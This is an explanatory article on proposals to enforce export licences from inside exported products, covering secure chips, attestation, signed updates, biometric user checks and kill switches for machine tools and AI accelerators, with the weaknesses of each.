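# An export-compliance technology stack: secure chip, cloud updates, user credentials and kill switch

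## Export licences and what happens after delivery

An export-compliance technology stack is a proposed system for enforcing an export licence from inside the exported product. It would combine a secure chip, software updates from the cloud, a check on who is operating the product (user credentialling), and a kill switch to disable the product after delivery. William Reinsch and Emily Benson set out the idea in *Digitizing Export Controls* (2021), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. They were responding to a US export control system in which officials can ask a great deal about a product before it ships but see very little of it afterwards.

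### Dual-use goods and the control list

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues the licences that exporters need to sell many of them abroad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in 2025 that the departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications.

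Whether a product needs a licence depends on where it is going and on its entry in the Commerce Control List. A five-axis milling machine, for example, can cut the curved surfaces of a turbine blade or a propeller because it moves a cutting tool and a block of metal relative to each other along three straight lines and around two axes of rotation simultaneously. Its entry is 2B001, where the 2 stands for materials processing and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. According to the online federal regulations, the eCFR, a five-axis machine falls under the entry if it can return to the same position, approaching from the same direction, to within 0.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on an axis shorter than one metre. The limit is 1.4 micrometres for axes of one to four metres and 6 micrometres for longer ones. The stated reasons for control are national security, nuclear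 non-proliferation and anti-terrorism. The entry exempts special-purpose machines that can make only certain products, such as crankshafts, faceted jewellery or dental prostheses.

Apart from such exemptions, these facts describe the machine, not its buyer. Two identical milling machines have the same code even if one will make parts for airliners and the other will make parts for fighters. Officials have to use the licence to address that difference.

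### What a licence asks for

The application names the importer who will take delivery, the end user (the person or organisation that will use the product) and the end use (what the product is for). The importer and end user can be different companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) gives the example of an Indian firm that imports thermal cameras from the United States and sells them to other Indian firms. Officials from the four departments approve the application, deny it or return it without action. If the buyer or the stated purpose worries them, they can first order a pre-licence check to verify that the importer is legitimate. If they are still worried, they can approve the sale with licence conditions, which limit who may use the product, where, or for what.

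Between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, the period GAO studied, officials attached conditions to 99 percent of the dual-use licences they approved for "countries of concern", a group that included China, India, Israel and Russia. Commerce had 54 standard conditions. One barred military end users and end uses, and another barred connecting the item to a wide-area network without US permission. Officials also wrote conditions to fit particular goods. A licence for chipmaking equipment might limit how small the circuit features it produced could be, and a licence for a chemical might allow its use only to make pharmaceuticals.

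For the milling machine, a licence might allow only a certain company to run it, at a certain plant, to make parts for civil aircraft. Commerce approved a similar arrangement in 1994, when it allowed the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to sell machine tools to a Chinese state aerospace company. The licences tied the tools to commercial aircraft production at a specific location, Time reported. Nothing in the machines enforced those conditions, and some of the machines went instead to a plant that built fighter aircraft and cruise missiles for the Chinese army. This is called diversion, the movement of an exported product to a place, user or use that its licence does not allow. McDonnell Douglas discovered the problem within months and was the first to warn the government, but Commerce's enforcement office took another six months to open a formal investigation, according to GAO's *Export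 Controls* (1996).

### Visits and paper

The government's main direct check on delivered goods is the post-shipment verification, in which a US official visits the end user. According to GAO's 2004 report, the official is instructed to find the goods, account for the whole shipment, establish whether the company is using the goods as the licence states, and note anything improper or evasive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes three possible ratings. "Favorable" means full compliance, "unfavorable" means signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the official could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or nobody could find the goods.

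Such visits are rare. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025. For China and Hong Kong, the inspector general counted 174 post-shipment verifications in fiscal year 2024 against some 1.79 million exports, or about one in ten thousand. The 1.79 million covers exports of every kind, most of which presumably needed no licence, so the ratio understates coverage. GAO's figure of 428 checks on 7,680 licences for countries of concern, or about 6 percent, is a fairer measure, but it describes practice more than twenty years ago.

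Visits that are ordered do not always take place. The inspector general reviewed 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open in BIS's tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 of the others, Chinese companies had unsatisfactory results, but BIS staff had failed to put them on the agency's watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the tracking system cannot send reminders and supervisors have to open each record by hand. BIS accepted the recommendations and added the 13 cases to its watch list, opened investigative leads on them, or did both.

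Inspections can also reveal too little about whether a company is obeying its licence conditions. GAO found in 2004 that 36 percent of the companies its staff visited or interviewed said US officials had not asked about the conditions or tried to verify them. Three-quarters of the officials who had carried out checks said they lacked training in key technologies such as electronics and telecommunications. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of their licence conditions. China also restricted access to sites. Commerce generally agreed with GAO's criticisms and said it had begun to fix the process, so these figures don't show how good inspections are today. But some of the difficulty has little to do with training, because an inspector who finds a milling machine in the right place still has to take someone's word for what it cut last month.

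BIS can also draw on tips from industry, classified information and audits of company records, according to Reinsch and Benson. They judge that the government's ability to monitor equipment outside China is relatively robust. The government can also punish a foreign company by refusing it future licences.

BIS also required users of some machine tools to report on how the machines were used. Current and former officials told CSIS that early licences restricted what a tool could make and required the end user to print out details of its operation while it ran. The printouts went to BIS for review. In other cases the government accepted quarterly reports from end users on what their machines had made. Reinsch and Benson do not say how many licences carried such terms or whether a printout ever revealed a violation.

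The printout condition is the clearest forerunner of the stack, because it required evidence of use as well as location. Its weakness is that the user under suspicion produced the evidence, and could leave out a job or type up a false page. Reinsch and Benson acknowledge that foreign firms can fabricate data and that officials usually monitor it infrequently. For the most sensitive machine tools, the government tended to judge quarterly reporting inadequate and deny the licence.

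### Digital signatures

A digital signature addresses one part of that weakness, which is that records are easy to alter or forge. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer's software computes a short fingerprint of it, a number that changes if even one character of the file changes, and combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can run a check, which in practice succeeds only if somebody used the matching private key to sign exactly that file. The public key does not help anyone forge a signature, because working out the private key from it would take impossibly long. So if a milling machine kept a private key in a chip that its owner could not read, it could sign its own production log, and an official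 with the public key could detect a change to a single line. A manufacturer can also sign a software update or a permission, and the machine can refuse anything without a valid signature. A signature does not prove that the log was true to begin with, and someone who steals the private key can sign anything.

### From the 2020 submission to the CSIS report

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify and control "emerging" and "foundational" technologies essential to national security, but did not list them. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for help with the foundational ones in *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020). Among other things, it requested examples of controls on end uses or end users, instead of or in addition to controls on the technology.

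Microsoft and the AI company OpenAI answered together that November. Microsoft had by then put more than $1 billion into OpenAI, as VentureBeat noted at the time. Their complaint was that a performance threshold cannot tell good uses from bad ones. The same facial-recognition software can find a missing child or a dissident. Under their proposal the government would decide who may use a sensitive technology and for what, and the technology itself would enforce the decision for as long as it was in use. Microsoft's public summary of the submission lists these features:

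- Identity verification, so that the product can tell whether an authorised person or organisation is using it.
- Information-flow controls, which govern the movement of data and help to establish whether the facts of a use match what the government has authorised.
- Tagging, so that the same controls apply to anything derived from the original technology.
- Hardware roots of trust, meaning protected circuits that hold keys and code on which a device's other security checks rely. Equipment with one could demand authorisation before code or data passed through it. Microsoft compared them to the chips that secure payments on mobile phones and stop cheating on game consoles.
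- Tamper resistance, for the sensitive technology and for the protective software and hardware around it.

The companies also suggested using AI that would get better at detecting forbidden users and uses as policy changed and people tried to evade the controls. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, as an example of a suitable technique. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented the proposal to the Senate Armed Services Committee three months later. In *Strengthening the Role of Digital Technology in Defending the Nation*, Smith (2021) warned that overly restrictive controls could deprive companies of the scale they need to compete, but said that some particularly sensitive cases might still warrant restriction.

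Reinsch and Benson developed this approach in more detail later in 2021, with industrial equipment as their main example. In their version, the manufacturer builds a specialised security chip into the product during production, and nobody can add it afterwards. The accompanying software updates continuously through the cloud, so users don't have to patch it. Operators gain access with a faceprint, a voice, a thumbprint or something equivalent, and a kill switch allows a remote shutdown. Microsoft's summary had mentioned neither cloud updates nor a remote shutdown. Reinsch and Benson also dropped tagging, which makes more sense for software than for industrial equipment. While it runs, the stack produces a stream of data about who is using the product and how, which is roughly what the old printouts were meant to supply.

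Reinsch and Benson acknowledged that separate companies already sold each capability and that the novelty lay in combining them. They thought the most similar integrated product probably came from the Chinese company Huawei. They also cited Microsoft's Xbox consoles as an existing use of the technology, which can monitor behaviour and shut a console down for misuse.

### What the CSIS report rests on

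Reinsch and Benson base their findings on interviews with current and former officials and people in industry. They thank fifteen contributors by name and mention others who preferred not to be listed. They describe a technology still on its way to market and report no test of a working system, so there are no figures for how often it would catch a diversion, how often it would wrongly flag an honest user, or how long a determined user would take to defeat it. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what licensing officials would want and what manufacturers would resist, but they are thin support for the conclusion that the stack is a "low-risk enhancement" to export controls, particularly when the interviewees themselves worried about hacking and privacy.

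Microsoft paid for the report and had a commercial interest in its conclusions. It had proposed the approach to BIS a year earlier, and Reinsch and Benson once refer to the technology as Microsoft's "solution". As an exporter, the company also stood to gain if controls on particular users replaced broader ones. CSIS states that the views are the authors' alone. Still, the favourable verdict deserves less weight than the doubts, because Microsoft had no reason to want the doubts published.

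Almost all the interviewees expected the stack to suit only a small range of goods. Machine tools were the most prominent, including the five-axis machines under entry 2B001. Interviewees also named lithography equipment (which prints circuit patterns onto silicon), high-performance computers, and 5G base stations, whose operator and location the stack could record. Reinsch and Benson could imagine adding drones, undersea vehicles and night-vision goggles used by foreign police forces, but Microsoft and OpenAI had themselves told BIS to reserve the technology for the most sensitive items.

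The CSIS report ruled out using the stack in parts and components. It also ruled out finished semiconductors because, by its account, the stack could go into chipmaking equipment but not into a microprocessor. Later proposals to build similar controls into AI chips therefore start from a product that the report excluded.

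## The secure chip and the cloud updates

Reinsch and Benson describe the chip and its cloud updates only briefly. They do not explain how such a chip would verify that a machine is still running its factory-installed software, or what would happen if its owner disconnected it.

Azure Sphere, a commercial system with the same two parts, shows how the design could work. Microsoft launched it in 2020 to secure small internet-connected devices such as appliances and sensors. It combines a microcontroller (a small, cheap computer on a single chip), an operating system that Microsoft maintains, and an online security service. The CSIS report never mentions Azure Sphere, so it may not be the product behind the proposal. The closest link between the two is the Xbox, which CSIS gave as an existing use of the stack. Microsoft says its Pluton security processor builds on technology used in both Xbox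 and Azure Sphere.

Microsoft (2026) announced on 20 March 2026 that it would retire Azure Sphere. Updates, security patches and attestation will stop on 31 July 2031, and the manufacturer of the MT3620, the first Azure Sphere chip, set 31 July 2026 as the chip's end of life. A factory may keep a milling machine for longer than the service's eleven years of support. An exporter who relied on such a service would need a guarantee that someone would run the servers for as long as the machine was in use.

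### A key made in the factory

A hardware root of trust starts with a secret key. Each Azure Sphere chip makes its own during manufacture, according to *Nineteen cybersecurity best practices used to implement the seven properties* (Nightingale and Orwick, 2020), a Microsoft paper on the product's design. A circuit gathers random noise and uses it to generate a private key and the matching public key. The chip stores both in fuses, tiny on-chip elements that it can write only once. Only the security circuit can read the private key, so even the most trusted software on the device cannot. Microsoft collects each chip's public key at the factory, which gives it a register of every genuine chip.

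Many manufacturers generate keys on a separate machine and copy them into the chip. That is an accepted practice, but someone could steal a key on the way.

The key pair also identifies the device. Each chip has a different private key, so a thief who extracts one can impersonate only that device. If every device had the same built-in password, one theft would expose them all.

Microsoft burns one more key into the fuses at the factory, a public key of its own. The device uses it for secure boot, a series of checks that runs whenever the power comes on:

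1. The processor runs a small program that is a permanent part of the chip.
2. That program uses Microsoft's public key to check the signature on the next program, called the bootloader, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The bootloader checks the program after it in the same way, and the checks continue up to the device manufacturer's own applications.

In a milling machine, the last program in this series might be the control software that enforces the licence conditions. If the owner replaced that software with an unrestricted version, the new version would not run because it would lack a valid signature. The permanent program is a weak point because nobody can correct a mistake in it after manufacture, so Microsoft's designers kept it as small as they could.

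The device also needs memory that its owner cannot edit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes two components that would provide it. Secure memory holds keys and other lasting values, and ideally only one designated part of the chip can read or change them. A monotonic counter holds a number that can go up but not down, even if someone cuts the power. A milling machine could use one to record its total cutting hours, so the owner could not erase a night's work from the total.

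### One attestation exchange

Secure boot happens inside the device, where no official can watch it. Attestation reports the result to a distant computer. To prepare for it, the chip keeps a running record of what it has loaded. Before each program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint with a hash function, H, and merges it into a special register:

new value = H(old value, H(program))

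The function is one-way, so nobody can calculate an earlier value from a later one, and only resetting the whole chip clears the register. The final value therefore depends on every program the chip has loaded and the order in which it loaded them.

Microsoft's *Anatomy of a secured MCU* sets out the exchange that follows, and Nightingale and Orwick add some details:

1. The device connects to Microsoft's security service and uses a stored certificate to check that the server is genuine.
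2. The service sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
3. The chip combines the random number with the value in the register, signs the result with its private key, and returns it with a signed list of measurements of the software.
4. The service checks the signature against the public key from the factory. It also recalculates what the register should contain and compares the two values.
5. If they match and Microsoft still trusts the software, the service issues two certificates, which are signed statements that vouch for the device. One allows the device to fetch updates, and the other allows it to connect to its owner's online services. Both expire after 24 hours.

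Sometimes the software is genuine but Microsoft no longer trusts it, perhaps because someone has found a serious flaw. The device then receives only the update certificate and has to install a newer version before it can use other services. If the signature or the register value is wrong, the device receives nothing.

The signature proves that the reply came from a chip in Microsoft's records, and the random number proves that it isn't a recording of an earlier reply. The register value proves which software the chip loaded. These proofs hold only if the private key is still secret. The circuit itself does the signing, so an attacker who controlled all the software on the device still could not forge a reply.

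The register lacks much of the information a licensing official would want. It records programs as they load, so it would not show whether someone later exploited a flaw in a running program. It does not record who is operating the machine or what the machine is making. It does not establish location either, although a location check can use the timing of signed replies.

Sensors are another problem. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a trusted module can process its input correctly and still produce an untrustworthy result if someone has corrupted the input. A chip that received false readings from a milling machine's spindle would sign a false production log.

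The exchange also identifies only the chip, not the machine around it. Even with a perfect attestation, an official would still have to assume that the chip was controlling the machine. O'Gara and colleagues mention one countermeasure, pairing, in which components compare identifiers and stop working if someone has recombined them. A box added later would be easier to bypass, which is presumably one reason to install the chip during production, as CSIS proposed.

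### Signed updates and old versions

After an Azure Sphere device passes attestation, it uses its update certificate to download new software. Only one program on the device, the security monitor, can write to permanent storage, and the device checks the new software's signature before running it. An application can postpone an update to avoid interrupting important work. Microsoft's *Defer device updates* gives the maximum delay as 24 hours for operating system updates and 167 hours, about a week, for application updates. A milling machine with the same limits could finish the part it was cutting before updating.

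In a rollback attack, an attacker reinstalls an old version of the software that has a known flaw. The old version passes the secure boot check because its signature is still valid. *How Azure Sphere prevents rollback attacks* (PennyO, 2020), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes two defences. The first uses a small set of fuses. To retire old releases permanently, Microsoft issues an update that burns a fuse. The bootloader then compares the number of burned fuses with the number that a release expects, so a device with three burned fuses would reject a release that expected two. Because the set is small, Microsoft burns fuses only when necessary, as it did in release 22.09 to block older versions with known flaws.

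The other defence is the daily attestation, which lets Microsoft stop trusting a single release without using up a fuse. However, it affects only devices that connect.

Rollback protection also leaves a gap, which Petrie (2024) describes for AI chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. The chip stores a minimum version number and accepts any signed firmware (the basic software that runs a piece of hardware) above it. If the minimum is 5, version 7 has a flaw, and version 8 repairs it, a chip whose owner never installs version 8 will keep accepting version 7. Petrie therefore recommends testing every release thoroughly before signing it. Attestation reports should also include the stored minimum, so that a regulator can confirm it has gone up.

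The CSIS report presented updates mainly as a way to keep the device secure without asking users to patch it, but updates could also carry new rules. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raised the possibility of using software updates to put changes to export regulations into effect. For example, if BIS decided that a milling machine should no longer make a certain kind of part, the manufacturer could sign an update containing the new limit, and the machine would enforce that limit once the update was installed. With a paper licence, BIS would have to rely on the user to read the new condition and obey it. An update could also relax a limit after a user had earned some trust.

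The power to sign updates is dangerous because whoever holds it can change what a machine will do after the customer has paid for it. A thief with the signing key could remove the controls from every machine that accepted the update, and Petrie warns that a dishonest employee could do similar damage. Microsoft lets very few employees use the key that matches the one in Azure Sphere's fuses. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to these controls unless several countries had approved it. That would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but it could delay an urgent repair.

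### Offline devices and unwilling owners

Azure Sphere's designers wanted devices to work without a connection. Nightingale and Orwick list "connectivity is optional" among their best practices, reasoning sensibly that battery-powered devices cannot count on a constant connection and that people would be unhappy if an appliance stopped working because their router had failed. Secure boot uses no certificates, so a disconnected device still starts up and runs its applications after its daily certificates expire, losing only its access to online services.

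The same choice would leave a serious loophole in export enforcement. The owner of a milling machine could unplug the network cable and keep cutting under last year's rules, without attestation or live data. Reconnecting would not update the machine immediately. Microsoft told a developer that the 24-hour limit on postponing an operating-system update starts only when the device comes back online and finds the update.

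Microsoft's remedy for lost or stolen devices doesn't solve the problem, because it works only through online services, and a milling machine can cut metal without them. Since 2025, customers have been able to ask Microsoft to stop issuing certificates to a particular device. Online services that rely on those certificates would then stop trusting the device (Microsoft, 2025).

The manufacturer would at least notice that a machine had stopped attesting, and could report it. But the machine might be in storage, or in a factory that keeps its equipment off the internet for security. One of Commerce's standard licence conditions barred unapproved connections to a wide-area network, so the stack might depend on a connection that the licence forbade.

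Reinsch and Benson do not discuss disconnected machines, but later proposals for AI chips offer some answers. In the design that CNAS sketched, a security module would block a chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date. An offline chip cannot detect that newer firmware exists, so in practice the module would need an operating licence, a signed digital permission that expires after a set time and without which the chip stops or slows down. Petrie considers how to get owners to install new firmware on chips they already have. Governments could compel them by law where possible. Otherwise, governments could make the update a condition of favourable treatment when the owner next applies to buy chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Those incentives might work on a company that expects to keep buying from the United States, but they would have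 little effect on one that got its chips through a smuggler.

A stricter rule also causes more disruption for honest users, since a fault in the network or the update service could stop a production line. Similarly, O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms from tamper sensors could disrupt a cluster of thousands of AI chips even if each chip rarely had one.

### From equipment to AI chips

The CSIS report gives no engineering reason for excluding finished semiconductors. The most likely reason is that Reinsch and Benson were thinking of a system added to a complete machine, made up of a separate security chip, a network connection, and some way to read a face or a thumbprint. A processor on its own has no camera or thumbprint reader, and the company that builds it into a computer may be in another country. That would also explain why they excluded parts and components. This reasoning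 would not apply to a lithography machine, which is a finished product with plenty of room for another chip.

In October 2023, BIS requested comments on technical solutions that might exempt some products from control entries 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. In one reply, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, argued that such solutions could supplement export controls and introduced its own project on governance mechanisms inside chips.

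CNAS argued in January 2024 that much of the necessary technology was already in wide use, including on the most advanced AI chips. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Petrie examined Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator (a processor built for AI calculations) whose product documentation describes secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 during manufacture and that the chip can produce attestation reports. The H100 therefore already has most of the parts of a hardware root of trust.

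The CSIS objection is therefore much weaker for AI accelerators than for processors in general. Accelerators also fit the report's expectation that the stack would suit a small range of sensitive goods. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023.

But Nvidia designed these features to protect the data of cloud customers who share hardware, not to enforce export controls. Ansari notes that they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. This matters under an export licence because the person with physical access to the chip may be the one breaking the rules. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close the gaps, with most of the work going into protection against tampering. A report from one chip would also reveal little about a large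 AI project, and might not show an auditor whether the whole operation was within the rules. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest studying how to combine authenticated reports from many chips.

### Ansari's feasibility ratings

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed proposals for controlling AI hardware published between 2022 and 2026, grouped them into 20 mechanisms, and rated how close each is to deployment on a four-level scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or product. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. Several mechanisms have more than one rating because they have an easier and a harder version.

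| Purpose | Mechanism | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Monitoring | Software that recognises AI training from usage patterns | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Monitoring | Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Monitoring | Power-consumption monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
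| Monitoring | Meters on the chip that count calculations | Requires R&D |
| Monitoring | Chip location tracking | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Monitoring | Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Near-term for a registry; currently deployable for trade-data analysis |
| Verification | Attestation of a chip's workload from a protected area of the chip | Requires R&D |
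| Verification | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Verifiable records from a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Remote attestation with cryptographic licensing | Near-term using commercial features; requires R&D against determined attackers |
| Verification | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |
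| Verification | Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Refusal of access by cloud providers | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on the chip |
| Enforcement | Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Enforcement | Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
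| Enforcement | Export controls on hardware | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Licensing and registration of large training runs | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D for enforcement in hardware |
| Enforcement | Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for full production controls |

The mechanisms that Ansari considers currently deployable rely on records, inspectors, electricity meters and existing law, and none needs a new feature inside the chip. Ansari's rating of remote attestation, the mechanism most like the secure chip in the CSIS proposal, depends on the attacker. The commercial technology is nearly ready for this use, but a version that could withstand a national government that has the chip still needs research.

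The ratings are the judgements of one researcher, Ansari, who relied on published work, did not test any hardware, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings are of limited use for assessing machine tools, which have different security chips and owners.

Ansari cites an estimate that new mechanisms, once developed, would need about four more years to become widespread as new chips replaced old ones. In that time, advanced chipmaking might spread beyond the few companies that now dominate it, which would make it harder for governments to insist on the mechanisms.

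### Delay, not denial

An owner who wants to defeat the chip can work on it in private indefinitely. Reinsch and Benson accept that somebody will probably succeed. They cite Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors from Intel, IBM and others that became public in January 2018, as evidence that no technology is completely secure. They expect the stack's protection to weaken over time, which would make its use "a game of delay, not denial".

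Later work supports their pessimism. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found vulnerabilities in SGX, a protected area in Intel processors meant to keep data safe even from the rest of the computer. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper. Nightingale and Orwick write that Azure Sphere's security properties do not guarantee that nobody will hack a device, but that they block some kinds of attack and make it possible to detect and repair others.

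Reinsch and Benson reply that the stack is still worth having if the government and American companies benefit in the meantime. They argue that if an attacker disables the stack, it will have provided no benefit, but if the attacker uses it to steal data or let an unauthorised person operate the machine, it will have created a new problem.

Their account of the first kind is too generous, because one of the main attractions of the stack is that it could allow exports the government would otherwise refuse. If BIS approved a milling machine only because it contained the stack, and the buyer then disabled the stack, the buyer would have a machine it could not otherwise have bought. The delay has to be long enough to justify that risk.

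That case is easier to make for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that accelerators last about three years, or that buyers upgrade every two. The manufacturer can repair known flaws in each new generation, and attackers have to start again. If a milling machine runs for twenty years, attackers have that long to find a way in. Software updates can repair some flaws during that time, but not a mistake in the chip's permanent program.

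Another reply is that an attack matters only if it works on many devices. Petrie argues that physical attacks on AI chips might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of them. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion by comparing types of attacker. Companies trying to avoid costs would mostly look for software weaknesses, which secure boot and signed firmware can in principle address. Well-funded groups could also attack some chips physically. Governments with specialised laboratories could defeat individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even they would do this thousands of times.

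This argument is also stronger for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers of the most advanced AI systems may use more than 100,000 chips, whereas a factory making parts for fighter aircraft could benefit from one diverted milling machine. The argument doesn't apply to attacks on a flaw in software that all the devices share, which can affect all of them at once even if their private keys differ. Ansari's greater worry about governments is that they might compromise a chip's design or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run.

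The cloud service is another shared target. CSIS acknowledges that it carries its own risks but argues that central updates improve basic security overall. CSIS also recommends keeping the hardware, cloud software and user checks separate so that each is harder to attack.

If nobody can make the chip impossible to defeat, manufacturers can still try to make attacks leave traces. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could interfere with it, and tamper-evident if an inspector could quickly and cheaply see that someone had. CNAS considers tamper evidence a relatively feasible next step for AI chips, and possibly sufficient where officials can make occasional inspections. Ansari compares this approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material.

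Someone still has to look for signs of tampering, and American officials rarely visit end users in China. Attestation could help them choose which sites to visit, for example by identifying machines that had stopped reporting or were running old software. But CNAS distinguishes between attackers who want to avoid discovery and those who do not care about it. A company that hopes to buy more American machines has good reason not to break a seal. A government that has decided to keep a machine for its weapons factories may not mind if an inspector finds the seal broken, and it can refuse to let the inspector in.

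## Checking who is using the product

User credentialling means checking that the person or organisation operating a device is an authorised one. Attestation cannot do this, because a milling machine with genuine software would send the same report whoever was at the controls. The CSIS report adds a login by faceprint, voice, thumbprint or something equivalent. But a thumbprint belongs to a person, and an export licence usually authorises a company. There are really four questions to answer:

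- Which device is this? The private key in the secure chip answers that.
- Which person is operating it?
- Which organisation is that person acting for? An engineer may have a second employer, or may be doing a favour for a friend at another plant.
- Does the export licence authorise that organisation? The answer can change after delivery, for example if someone else buys the company.

### What each check establishes

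A password shows that the operator knows a secret, which anyone who knows it can pass on. A hardware key is a small device that holds a private key and signs a random challenge, much as the secure chip does during attestation. The signature shows that the operator has the device, which is difficult to copy, but the operator could easily have borrowed it.

A fingerprint or faceprint shows that the operator closely matches a person registered earlier. It is much harder to lend than a password, but it proves the operator's identity only if whoever registered it checked that identity properly. In 2021, CSIS cited the bank HSBC's use of the spoken phrase "my voice is my password". Voice checks have become less reliable since then because software can now imitate a voice from a short recording.

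The supplier checks a customer's identity before anyone logs in, a process banks call "know your customer". It examines the company's registration, owners, address and line of business to establish which organisation it is dealing with. This check can't show who is using the machine at a given time.

### A login on a milling machine

Reinsch and Benson do not describe a login step by step. On a milling machine with a fingerprint reader, it could work like this:

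1. Enrolment: A supervisor checks an employee's identity document and job, and the employee places a finger on the reader several times. The software reduces the scans to a template, a set of measurements such as the positions where ridges end or split. It stores the template in secure memory with a user number, say 17.
2. Matching: At the start of a shift, the employee enters 17 and touches the reader. The machine measures the finger again and calculates a score for its similarity to the template. It accepts the employee if the score reaches a set threshold.
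3. Authorisation: The machine looks up user 17 in a list signed by the manufacturer. The list gives the user's employer, the jobs that the export licence allows, and an expiry date.
4. Log entry: The machine records the time, the user number, the job and whether it allowed the job to start. The secure chip signs the entry.

The threshold is a compromise. If it is too low, the machine will admit strangers, and if it is too high, it will lock out an employee with a cut finger. Suppose the reader wrongly accepts a stranger in 1 of every 10,000 comparisons. Asking for a user number first means that the machine makes only one comparison. If it instead compared the finger with the templates of all 50 employees, the chance of at least one false match would be

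1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50 ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200, assuming the comparisons are independent. The factory would also need a fallback for employees whom the reader wrongly rejects. If that is a supervisor's password, an intruder will go after the password and ignore the reader.

Matching a fingerprint requires only the stored template and the new scan, which are both already on the machine. The result is a yes or a no, so the log doesn't need to include the fingerprint. CSIS notes that manufacturers could ask for a design that keeps this personal data on the machine. Keeping it there also limits the damage from a theft, because a central store of templates from many factories would be an attractive target, and a company can't replace a stolen fingerprint as it would a password.

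The disadvantage is that an official who reads the log learns only that user 17 passed. If a factory manager registered a stranger's finger under an engineer's name, every later login by the stranger would look correct. Someone from outside the company therefore needs to attend enrolment, or at least check it afterwards.

### The supercomputer safeguards

American officials faced the same problem in the 1990s with powerful computers, which can help to design weapons. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002), dropped the word "supercomputer" from the rules but listed safeguards that officials could attach to a licence for any computer fast enough to need one. For a group of countries that included China, India, Pakistan and Russia, the licence requirement began at a lower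 computer speed for military and weapons-related users than for other buyers.

The buyer had to sign a safeguard plan containing whichever conditions the agency selected. Many of them concerned who could use the computer:

- "Restricted nationals", meaning citizens of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, could not have passwords or use the computer without US permission. Nobody else could do work on it for them either.
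- Software had to admit only authorised people, detect attempts at unauthorised access, and record usage.
- Usage logs had to show at least who used the computer, when, and how much of its time they took. A second set of logs recorded each user's project and its purpose.
- Security staff had to change passwords often and at unpredictable intervals. Anyone who misused a password lost access.
- If the licence allowed terminals outside the computer centre, security staff had to verify the identity and password of each remote user before letting them in.

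The Bureau of Export Administration could also address the enrolment problem by requiring the exporter's representatives to be present when the buyer's security staff created accounts and assigned passwords. Only those representatives could change the password system. A licence could also require an audit every three months by an independent consultant approved by both governments and paid by the buyer.

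This is a close precedent for user credentialling, although it relied on people where the stack would rely on a chip. It was also labour-intensive. The agency estimated that each log would take five minutes and each monthly report half an hour, but these estimates covered only the paperwork. The possible conditions included round-the-clock supervision and an exporter's representative on site.

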